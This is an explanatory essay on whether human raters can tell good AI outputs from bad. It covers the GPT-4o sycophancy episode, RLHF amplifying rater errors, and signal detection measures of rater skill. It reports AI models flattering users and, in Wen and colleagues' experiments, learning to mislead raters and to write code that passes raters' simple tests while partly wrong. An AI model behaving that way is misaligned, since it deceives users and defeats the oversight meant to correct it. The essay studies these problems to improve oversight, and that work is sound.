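# Which human raters can tell good AI behaviour from bad, and why expertise may not predict it

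## What do human raters do for AI systems, and what would make one good at it?

Human raters judge what AI systems produce, such as an answer to a question, a summary, a program, or an action that a system proposes to take. AI companies use these judgements to train their models, to evaluate them, and to stop mistakes before they do harm. Red-teamers, who do a related job, try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can find and fix the failures. All this work is useful only if the people doing it can tell a good output from a bad one. Hiring experts in the subject is the obvious way to find such people, but it may not be the right one, because knowing a subject and noticing a machine's mistakes in it are, at least in principle, separate skills.

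In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that informed the launch tracked sycophancy. A small group of users had tried the model in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's own expert testers had also talked to it. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style, but a few said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against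 the users' approval, launched the model, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Users' approval had already shaped the model, because the update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs data can favour agreeable replies. Much the same kind of judgement, whether users liked what they saw, therefore helped to cause the fault and then to get the update approved.

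The episode is weak evidence that experts judge better than the crowd. OpenAI does not say how many testers objected, or how often similar unease about earlier updates had proved unfounded. That rate matters because a tester who finds every update slightly off would also have been right this time.

A rater's discrimination is how well they separate bad outputs from good ones, and their threshold is how much evidence of a fault they want before rejecting an output. A rater who rejects everything catches every bad output (each one a hit) but also throws out every good one (each a false alarm). If a rater accepts everything, there are no false alarms, but every bad output gets through (each a miss). These two raters have opposite records, but neither can tell good outputs from bad. Psychologists have formulas for estimating discrimination and threshold separately, but the formulas need a ground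 truth, which is an independent standard for which outputs were in fact bad.

### Where human judgement enters

Human raters contribute most directly to training, where they pick the better of two replies to the same prompt or score a single reply. The leading companies still pay people to do this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in 2026, describes hiring workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

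People also write the labels later used to measure models. QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, is a typical case. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* how panels of three to five people, with no time limit, decided which answer to each question was correct. Mistakes in these labels are hard to find because people normally use the labels to check for mistakes.

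A newer job is checking the work of agents, which are AI systems that act as well as answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore arranged a test in which the correct response was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

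Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check at the time, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. The testers still did poorly, but the result does not show why. Some may have read the command and missed the danger, and others may have clicked "yes" without reading it. To begin separating these explanations, one would need the testers' false-alarm rate, which the study as reported does not give.

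Red-teamers have to do more than recognise bad output, because they must first get the system to produce it. Much of the search for such output is now automated. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert humans and external testers, along with more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to look for "universal jailbreaks", which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests.

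### How a wrong approval becomes a lesson

If a rater approves a bad output while checking finished work, only that output gets through. Approving one during training has a larger effect, because the model learns to produce more like it. The standard method for training on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a rater's error affects the trained model.

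Suppose a user's message contains a false belief. The model writes two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake, and raters choose between them. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that assigns each reply a score $r$, so that differences in score reproduce the raters' choices. In the common Bradley-Terry version,

$$P(\text{agreeing reply preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{correct}})}}.$$

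If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the fitted gap in score is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The procedure does not mark those choices as errors, so the reward model learns to score agreement a little higher than correction.

The last step adjusts the original model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of a reply $y$ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\beta$ stands for how hard the developers push towards reward. If these two replies are the only ones possible and the original model gives each half the time, the trained model agrees with the false belief 60% of the time at $\beta=1$, which matches the raters. Higher values of $\beta$ amplify the raters' mild preference, so the model agrees 88% of the time at $\beta=5$ and 98% at $\beta=10$.

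Real reward models also favour sycophantic replies, though on a minority of prompts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Optimisation magnifies whichever preference the reward already contains, good or bad.

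Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons why raters would prefer a reply that agrees with a mistake. The agreeing reply may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows better, or the rater may share the misconception. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, feedback should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person holds the mistaken belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects feedback in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning beyond agreement, to biases that come from the state a rater is in when judging.

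Wen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, then trained it further with RLHF. They gave 35 raters three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. After RLHF, raters approved its answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions that both versions got wrong, the rate at which raters approved the wrong answer (the paper's "false positive rate") rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. In the condition with the higher overall error rate, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

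The programming half of the experiment shows more clearly what the model had learned. In a pilot, raters tended to check each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the raters' tests despite being partly wrong. The raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, even though they had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The models were small and the raters were hurried, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But the direction is what one would expect if training favours errors that raters don't check for. A rater's blind spots then matter more after training, because more of the model's errors fall within them.

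### Five things that pass for expertise

A company might hire a cardiologist to check a chatbot's answers about chest pain. The cardiologist has a credential, in this case a medical licence, and twenty years of experience. The company could test the cardiologist's knowledge of the subject separately, since many people with the same licence and experience would miss questions about a drug that came out last spring. None of this shows whether the cardiologist is familiar with AI outputs and knows, for example, that a chatbot can invent a reference as fluently as it quotes a real one. The company may also have no record of measured performance, meaning how often the cardiologist has accepted bad answers and rejected good ones.

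People use "expert" for all five, and easily shift from one meaning to another. OpenAI's expert testers in the GPT-4o case were experienced model designers who knew the company's written rules for model behaviour. Their expertise was familiarity with AI outputs, so we can infer little from the episode about whether a doctor or a lawyer would have sensed the same thing. Wen and colleagues recruited raters by background, then checked their skills by their error rate. Most of the QuALITY raters described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering.

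Because of these differences, one study could find that years of work make no difference to how many bad outputs people catch, and another that a high score on a subject test makes a large difference, without the two contradicting each other. Measured performance is a sample of what an employer wants, whereas a licence or a long career is at best a sign of it. It is also the hardest to get, because someone has to know the right answers first. A good record on one kind of output is useful only if it carries over to the next.

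### Where the question came from

Irving and Askell raised these problems in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written when both worked at OpenAI. The paper discusses debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the one that gave the most useful true information. Debate is meant to let people judge arguments that they can follow but could not have constructed. However, a weak judge might reward whichever debater best exploits the judge's biases, and training would then reinforce those arguments. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work only with judges above some level of ability, and they did not know whether most people are above it.

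They asked whether anyone could pick out the good judges. They suggested comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or known experts. Ideally, a method for filtering judges would work without an independent source of truth, since debate is meant for questions that have none. But to test the method, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not.

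Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the way that Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. The superforecasters stayed accurate for years and improved with practice. Irving and Askell doubted that subject experts would automatically qualify. They noted that domain expertise seems to reduce some biases, but that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Expertise also often fails to transfer between fields, and they thought that skill at weighing arguments might transfer where knowledge does not. They had very little evidence for this hypothesis. In one informal debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate,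 the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the truthful side.

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In October 2025 he gave the keynote at a conference, described in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, that aimed to draw specialists from other fields into alignment work. The institute's research agenda, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, credits the 2019 paper for many of its questions about raters. The questions include whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether discussion before rating helps, and whether non-experts can judge an AI system's reliability from surface features, as they sometimes do with human experts.

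The most recent statement of the problem comes from Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, with Irving among the co-authors. They argue that training and oversight depend on human judgement at every stage and that researchers have barely examined its psychology. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- Judgement is biased and shifts with context.
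- People's values are plural, and they contest them.
- Attention and throughput are limited.
- So is the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- Supervisors can verify only as much as their expertise allows.

Hiring a specialist directly addresses the last of these, but it is much less clear that this improves attention. The testers who let the dangerous command through were professionals, and the command was meant to be obvious.

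One working assumption in AISI's agenda is that every output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at the time, because its consequences may turn out plainly good or bad. Without this assumption, we could measure whether raters agree but not whether they are right. The assumption is hard to apply where people disagree about values. Even when an output does have a true quality, people may learn it too late for it to be useful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on the loosely defined, hard-to-check tasks of AI safety research, and that developers might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

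The agenda also assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than the people rating it. If so, better-qualified raters can narrow the gap but never close it, and a useful rater is someone who can catch faults in work they could not have done themselves. Not every case is hard in this way. For example, users didn't need more knowledge than GPT-4o to notice that its responses were flattering them.

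## How can the ability to tell good from bad be separated from a habit of accepting?

In Anthropic's coding study, testers approved a clearly dangerous command about 86% of the time. They may have been poor at recognising danger, or they may have had doubts but wanted a great deal of evidence before rejecting anything. The difference matters to an employer because better raters would fix the first problem, while different instructions might fix the second.

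Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure the ability to tell good from bad separately from a habit of accepting. Researchers developed it in the 1950s from statistical decision theory, and psychologists use it mostly for experiments on sight and hearing. Others have applied it to baggage screeners and to doctors reading mammograms. A handbook chapter by Landy, *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces it with the example of someone who, on a foggy night, hears what may be footsteps, sees what may be a figure, and has to decide whether a person is coming.

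The signal is whatever the observer is trying to detect. For a rater of AI outputs, the signal is a fault, which the rater reports by rejecting the output. The textbook term for accepting a good output is "correct rejection", which is confusing here because the rater has accepted the output.

### Turning verdicts into d′ and c

The theory treats each verdict as two steps. The rater forms an impression of how strong the evidence of a fault is, represented as a single number, and then rejects the output if that number is above their threshold. Bad outputs tend to produce higher numbers than good ones, but the numbers vary, so a clumsy good answer can look worse than a polished bad one. In the standard version, the numbers for good outputs form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and those for bad outputs form another of the same width with a higher average.

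Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The threshold, $c$, is measured from the point halfway between them. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the rater's hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$ are enough to work out both numbers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The function $z(p)$ gives the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a proportion $p$ of the curve's area to its left, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. If a rater rejects 10% of good outputs, their threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the peak for good outputs, because 10% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point. If they also reject 60% of bad outputs, the threshold lies 0.25 standard deviations below the peak for bad outputs, so the peaks are 1.53 standard deviations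 apart.

A positive $c$ means the threshold is above the halfway point and the rater leans towards accepting. Papers define $c$ differently, so the sign and size of a published value need checking. Landy measures $c$ from the peak for good outputs, which makes it larger by $d'/2$. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people deciding whether to take an AI system's advice, a negative $c$ means a lean towards accepting.

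For the coding study, we know $H$, the share of harmful commands the testers rejected (13.6%), but not $F$, the share of harmless commands they rejected. Suppose we treat the testers as one large rater. If they also rejected 13.6% of harmless commands, $d'$ is zero and their few rejections were random. If they rejected only 1% of harmless commands, $d'$ is about 1.2 and $c$ is about 1.7, which would mean they were fairly good at spotting danger but leaned very strongly towards approving.

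The formulas break down when a rater catches every bad output or raises no false alarms, because $z(1)$ and $z(0)$ are infinite. One standard repair, which Landy takes from a 1995 paper by Hautus, is to add half an output to each of the four counts. The hit rate becomes

$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{number of bad outputs} + 1},$$

and the false-alarm rate changes in the same way. Another common repair adjusts only the rate that came out as 0 or 1, but Hautus, as Landy reports, suggests that always adjusting all four counts is less biased.

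The correction can distort $d'$ on small tests. A perfect score gives a $d'$ of 3.96 on 20 bad and 20 good outputs but 5.16 on 100 of each, so for very good raters $d'$ partly reflects the length of the test. The problem is worse when the numbers of bad and good outputs are very unequal. Someone who accepts everything has no discrimination, but on a test with 5 bad outputs and 95 good ones the correction gives them a $d'$ of about 1.2. With equal numbers it correctly gives zero.

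### Two raters with the same accuracy

Suppose two raters each judge 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 bad outputs) | 60 | 90 |
| False alarms (of 100 good outputs) | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| $d'$ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| $c$ | +0.51 | −0.51 |

The raters are equally accurate and, by this measure, equally able to tell good from bad, but rater B rejects more readily. Rater A accepts four times as many bad outputs as rater B, and rater B rejects four times as many good ones as rater A.

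Their accuracies match only because half the outputs in the test were bad. When the base rate of bad outputs is $\pi$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F).$$

At a base rate of 5% bad outputs, which is closer to what someone checking a competent system might see, rater A scores 88.5% and rater B 61.5%, although neither has changed how they judge. A third person who accepts everything without reading it scores 95%, higher than either rater, with a $d'$ of zero.

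Researchers can easily mistake a difference in how readily people say yes for a difference in ability. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, imagines a speed-dating study in which men and women guess which of their partners are interested in them, when only 15% are. Both sexes are equally able to tell who is interested ($d'$ = 0.5), but the men assume interest more readily, so the women are right 67.5% of the time and the men 51.4%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that women are more perceptive.

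Scoring only the false statements a rater catches creates the opposite problem, because a rater can get full marks by rejecting everything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which describes the design of a commercial test of how well people work with AI. They recommend placing true but surprising statements next to the false ones, so that raters who reject statements indiscriminately lose marks.

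### Where the threshold ought to be

The best threshold depends on how common bad outputs are and how serious each kind of mistake is, so no fixed value, including $c = 0$, is right for every job.

Call the rater's evidence about an output $x$. If they reject it, they lose something only if it was good, so the expected cost is $C_{\text{FA}} \times P(\text{good}\mid x)$, where $C_{\text{FA}}$ is the cost of a false alarm. If they accept it, the expected cost is $C_{\text{miss}} \times P(\text{bad}\mid x)$. They should reject when accepting would cost more. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a fault into the probability of a fault given the evidence, lets us rewrite that condition as

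$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{bad})}{P(x \mid \text{good})} \;>\; \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this evidence is to come from a bad output than from a good one. The right side, $L^*$, is the value that ratio must exceed. $L^*$ is higher when faults are rare and lower when misses do more harm. If the two bell curves have equal width, the best threshold is $c^* = \ln(L^*)/d'$.

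When 5% of outputs are bad, there are 19 good outputs for each bad one. A rater with the same discrimination as A and B should then behave as follows:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best $c$ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.92 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 19 | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| 100 | −1.08 | 97% | 62% |

When the two mistakes are equally bad, this rater does best by accepting nearly everything and catching one in eight of the bad outputs. That gives an accuracy of 95.3%, barely better than accepting every output without reading it. A company that paid its raters for accuracy at this base rate would be rewarding them for accepting nearly everything.

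The sign of $c$ therefore doesn't show whether a rater has an acceptance bias. Rater A leans towards accepting, but rejects far too much if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. A's threshold is best when a miss is about 8.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's when it is about 42 times as bad. If a miss is 19 times as bad, A has an acceptance bias, B has the opposite bias, and their thresholds do equally badly. Acceptance bias should be measured as the gap between a rater's $c$ and the best $c$ for the job, which requires someone to judge how bad each kind of mistake is.

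People struggle to find the best threshold, even when they know the payoffs. Landy reports that when experimenters change the base rate or the payoffs, observers usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and that they are especially bad at this when the signal is very common or very rare. Choosing a threshold is hard for baggage screeners because bombs are very rare, which calls for a high threshold, but also very destructive, which calls for a low one. Many people who check AI outputs face much the same problem.

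How readily a person should accept an AI system's advice also depends on how accurate the system is compared with them. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral threshold works best if the two are about equally accurate. If the system is more accurate, the person benefits from accepting more of its advice, and the benefit grows with their ability to tell good advice from bad. A readiness to accept that suits one system can therefore be a fault with another.

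### Ratings on a scale, and choices between two outputs

A verdict alone shows how a rater judges at only one threshold, but also asking how sure they are shows how they judge at several. Suppose a rater sorts the same 200 outputs into three piles.

| Pile | Bad outputs | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 60 | 10 |
| Unsure | 30 | 30 |
| Accept | 10 | 60 |

This person has rater A's record if we count the unsure pile as accepted, and rater B's if we count it as rejected. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Changing the cut-off moves a rater along their curve, while better discrimination moves the whole curve towards the corner where the rater catches every bad output and rejects no good ones.

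The area under the curve, or AUC, measures the ability to tell good from bad as one number that doesn't depend on any particular threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a worse rating than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The three piles allow 10,000 pairings of a bad output with a good one. The bad output is in the worse pile in 7,200 of them and the two are tied in 2,100, so the AUC is (7,200 + 1,050)/10,000, or 0.825. The smooth curve for a $d'$ of 1.53 has an area of 0.86. The piles give a lower AUC because, with only three grades, outputs that the rater might have been able to rank end up in the same pile.

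Much of the human feedback used in training consists of choices between two outputs. If one is good and the other bad, the theory predicts a simple relation between this task and judging outputs one at a time. The rater now has two noisy impressions to compare, and the difference between them has a spread $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either alone, so

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{proportion correct}).$$

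Landy also proves that the proportion of pairs a rater gets right equals the AUC for the same rater judging outputs one at a time. Raters A and B would each pick the good output about 86% of the time.

That makes pairwise choice a fair test of discrimination, but a company that used it to hire raters could not tell A from B, because a person who must choose one of the two never has to decide whether either is acceptable. Suppose A and B then moved to approving an agent's commands. A would let through 40% of the bad ones and B 10%, and nothing in their earlier scores would have predicted it. (Pairwise choice has a bias of its own, as people often favour whichever item comes in a particular position.)

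The format also hides cases where both outputs are bad. If a model gets 30% of its answers wrong, and its two attempts at a question fail independently, both will be wrong 9% of the time. The share is higher on hard questions, where the attempts tend to fail together. The rater still has to pick one answer, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score that answer higher. It can't learn that both were unacceptable, because it fits only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave its predictions unchanged.

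### How many outputs does a test need?

Rater A's 60 hits might have been 55 or 65 with a different hundred bad outputs. The usual approximation for the resulting uncertainty in $d'$ is

$$\text{SE}(d') \approx \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_{\text{bad}}\,\phi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{good}}\,\phi(z(F))^2}},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at the given point and each $n$ is a number of outputs. For rater A, the hits contribute 0.016 under the root and the false alarms 0.029, so the standard error is about 0.21. The false alarms matter more because 10% is out in the tail of the curve, where a small change in a proportion is a large change in position.

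A 95% interval for rater A's $d'$ therefore runs from about 1.1 to 2.0. With 20 outputs of each kind, the standard error is 0.48 and the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.5, which is wide enough to include both weak and excellent raters.

Comparing two raters takes more outputs, because both scores are uncertain. For an observed difference of 0.5 in $d'$ to be statistically significant, two raters with error rates like A's would each have to judge about 140 outputs of each kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, each would need about 285 of each kind. Few people will complete a test of 570 outputs, so selection tests have to be short, and short tests can screen out the worst raters but can't rank the rest.

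Thresholds are easier to measure than discrimination, because the standard error of $c$ is half that of $d'$ and people's thresholds can be far apart. Twenty outputs of each kind would usually be enough to show that B rejects more readily than A, but not to show which of them discriminates better.

If 5% of outputs in ordinary work are bad, a rater would have to judge about 2,000 to see 100 bad ones, so tests include a much higher share of bad outputs. If the theory holds, $d'$ should carry over from the test to the job, but $c$ probably won't, because people adjust their thresholds to how often they see bad outputs.

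These sums treat all the verdicts as independent. In most studies the same raters judge the same outputs, and some outputs attract rejections whether or not they are bad, perhaps because they are badly written. Samara's tutorial, though its examples come from dating, covers this structure too. It fits a single regression to every verdict:

$$P(\text{reject}) = \Phi(a + b \times \text{bad}),$$

where "bad" is 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one, and $\Phi$ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. In this form $b$ is $d'$, and $c$ is $-(a + b/2)$. Each rater then gets their own $a$ and $b$, and each output its own adjustment to $a$. Such a model can show, for example, whether years of experience go with a higher $d'$, a different $c$, or neither. Studies that ignore the shared outputs tend to overstate how precise their results are.

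### The case for applying the theory to oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the fullest argument for using these measures in the supervision of AI, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Legislation and ethical guidelines in many countries call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, meaning oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system. They argue that such oversight depends on people detecting errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Whether someone reports an error depends on how well they can detect it and how much evidence they want before reporting it. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one, and signal detection theory provides a way to find out which.

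*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, and some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. The signal here was the theme rather than a fault, so a lower $c$ means that people were more willing to say the theme was present. Recommendations lowered $c$ by 0.19, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. A tool that let people explore the evidence without recommending an answer had no significant effect on $c$. Accuracy and $d'$ did not differ significantly between the groups, so an evaluation based on accuracy would have missed the effect of the recommendations.

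Participants who knew more about the task had a higher $d'$, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection against the shift. That is a broad conclusion to draw from lay people solving word puzzles, and with only twenty judgements from each person, the study could have missed modest differences in $d'$. Still, it is a concrete example of knowledge improving $d'$ without changing the threshold.

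The theory could also give regulators something to test. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that someone has warned the overseers about trusting the system too much, or run an experiment to count how many errors the overseers catch. Experiments are expensive and their results may not transfer to other settings, but a company can pass the checklist even if its overseers catch no errors.

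Even researchers who favour this approach don't always use its measures. Langer and Schlicker co-wrote *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The system was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

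Accuracy is hard to interpret in this design because the share of bad recommendations rose from 10% to 100%, which would change a person's accuracy even if their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the 58% accuracy is the hit rate, and false alarms were impossible. In the first block each person saw only one wrong recommendation, far too few to estimate a hit rate. The study shows that participants followed many wrong recommendations, but it can't show whether their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones changed as the system failed.

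### Does a rater really work this way?

All of these calculations depend on a model with two bell curves and a movable threshold. *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis* (Szalma and Hancock, 2013) lists the model's assumptions, including that both curves are normal with the same spread and that the threshold is independent of the distance between them.

The standard formula for $d'$ assumes that good and bad outputs are equally spread, which is doubtful for AI outputs. Good answers may all look much alike, while bad ones range from the absurd to the nearly perfect. Suppose a rater judges how bad each output seems and accepts those below a threshold. Good outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, and bad ones have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. With the threshold at 0, the formula gives a $d'$ of 1.0. Raising the threshold to 2 doubles $d'$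 to 2.0, although the rater has only become more willing to accept outputs.

The tie between A and B also depends on good and bad outputs being equally spread out. If bad outputs are twice as spread out as good ones, A's record implies an AUC of 0.79 and B's implies 0.90, which makes B clearly the better rater. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't show whether the spreads are equal, but graded ratings can, and they are easy to collect. Plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ for the different cut-offs gives a straight line with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal, and a slope of one half in this example. Szalma and Hancock advise against using $d'$ when the slope isn't 1. The AUC is safer in that case.

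The assumption that raters judge on a single scale of evidence may itself be wrong. Checking an AI's answer is often a search for one particular thing, such as an invented reference. Landy describes "threshold models", in which the observer either detects something or doesn't, and sometimes guesses. In the simplest version, a rater never "finds" a fault in a good output, so every false alarm is a guess. The share of faults they truly detect is then $(H-F)/(1-F)$, which is 56% for A and 83% for B, so B is again ahead. A claim that two raters discriminate equally well depends heavily on the choice of model when their thresholds are very different, and much less when their thresholds are similar.

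Outputs can also be bad in several ways at once. A rater might be very good at spotting wrong arithmetic but very bad at spotting flattery, and a single $d'$ averages the two according to how many of each the test contains. An easy remedy is to calculate a separate hit rate for each kind of fault, although each kind then needs its own set of bad outputs.

Inattention causes a different problem, because the theory assumes that the rater looks at every output. Suppose rater B gets tired, reads half the outputs and approves the rest unread. B still judges the outputs they read as well as before, but their overall hit rate falls to 45% and their false-alarm rate to 20%. These rates give a $d'$ of 0.72 and a $c$ of +0.48, as if B had lost half their ability and begun to lean towards accepting. So even if Anthropic had reported its testers' false-alarm rate, readers could not have told from it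 whether the testers misjudged the dangerous command or never read it. They would also have needed something like a record of how long each tester spent on the request.

The last assumption is that each output is simply good or bad. This is reasonable for a sum or a program with a complete set of tests, but much less so for fairness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that applying the theory to unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. The 2025 paper on compliance adds that the competing definitions can't all be satisfied at once. A hiring recommendation might be fair by a standard that compares equally qualified applicants and unfair by one that compares acceptance rates across groups. The same rater's verdicts would then give two different values of $d'$, each correct by its own standard.

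Some faults appear only across many outputs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of group fairness, which someone has to monitor over days or weeks of decisions. If a system turns down slightly too many women, each refusal may look reasonable by itself. A rater who sees the decisions one at a time will miss the pattern however skilled they are, and a low $d'$ would reflect what they were shown more than how well they judge. Gaube and colleagues would give this work to people who see aggregated data.

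Other faults come in degrees, as when a summary is mostly right but leaves out a caveat. Szalma and Hancock test a "fuzzy" version of the theory for such cases. Each item gets a value $s$ between 0 and 1 for how far it counts as a signal, and each response a value $r$ for how strongly the observer reports one. A single judgement can then be partly a hit and partly a miss:

$$\text{hit} = \min(s, r), \qquad \text{miss} = \max(s-r, 0), \qquad \text{false alarm} = \max(r-s, 0).$$

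If a summary is bad to degree $s = 0.7$ and the rater marks it 0.5, the judgement counts as 0.5 of a hit and 0.2 of a miss. The hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of $s$, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of $1-s$. Both rates go into the usual formulas. In Szalma and Hancock's experiments, the resulting curves met the assumptions of normality and equal spread, and $d'$ was higher than with the all-or-nothing method when the items were ambiguous. A higher $d'$ doesn't prove that the measure is better, though partial credit for a partial fault does seem fairer to the rater.

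The fuzzy method requires an even more precise answer key, because someone has to decide that the summary is bad to degree 0.7 rather than 0.4. Errors in the key also affect the ordinary method. If a rater correctly rejects an output that the key wrongly lists as good, the rejection counts as a false alarm.

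## How can anyone know which outputs were really bad?

Every estimate of a rater's discrimination relies on someone's list of which outputs were bad, and such lists contain mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the outputs listed as bad are really good, and 10% of those listed as good are really bad. Rater A, who rejects 60% of truly bad outputs and 10% of truly good ones, will reject $0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 55\%$ of the outputs listed as bad and $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 15\%$ of those listed as good. A's measured $d'$ falls from 1.53 to 1.16, although A's judgments have not changed.

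| Wrong labels in each class | Rater A's measured hit rate | Rater A's measured false-alarm rate | Rater A's measured $d'$ | Measured $d'$ of a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | no limit |
| 5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 1.34 | 3.29 |
| 10% | 55% | 15% | 1.16 | 2.56 |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 1.68 |

Someone who guesses scores zero with any of these keys, so faulty labels narrow the gap between good and poor raters' scores. A study might find no difference between experts and other people simply because its key was too inaccurate to reveal one.

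Errors in the key distort a rater's measured $d'$ more when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 5% of outputs are bad, and whoever writes the key mislabels 10% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones. Because good outputs are so common, about two thirds of the outputs labelled bad are actually good, and rater A's measured $d'$ drops to 0.62.

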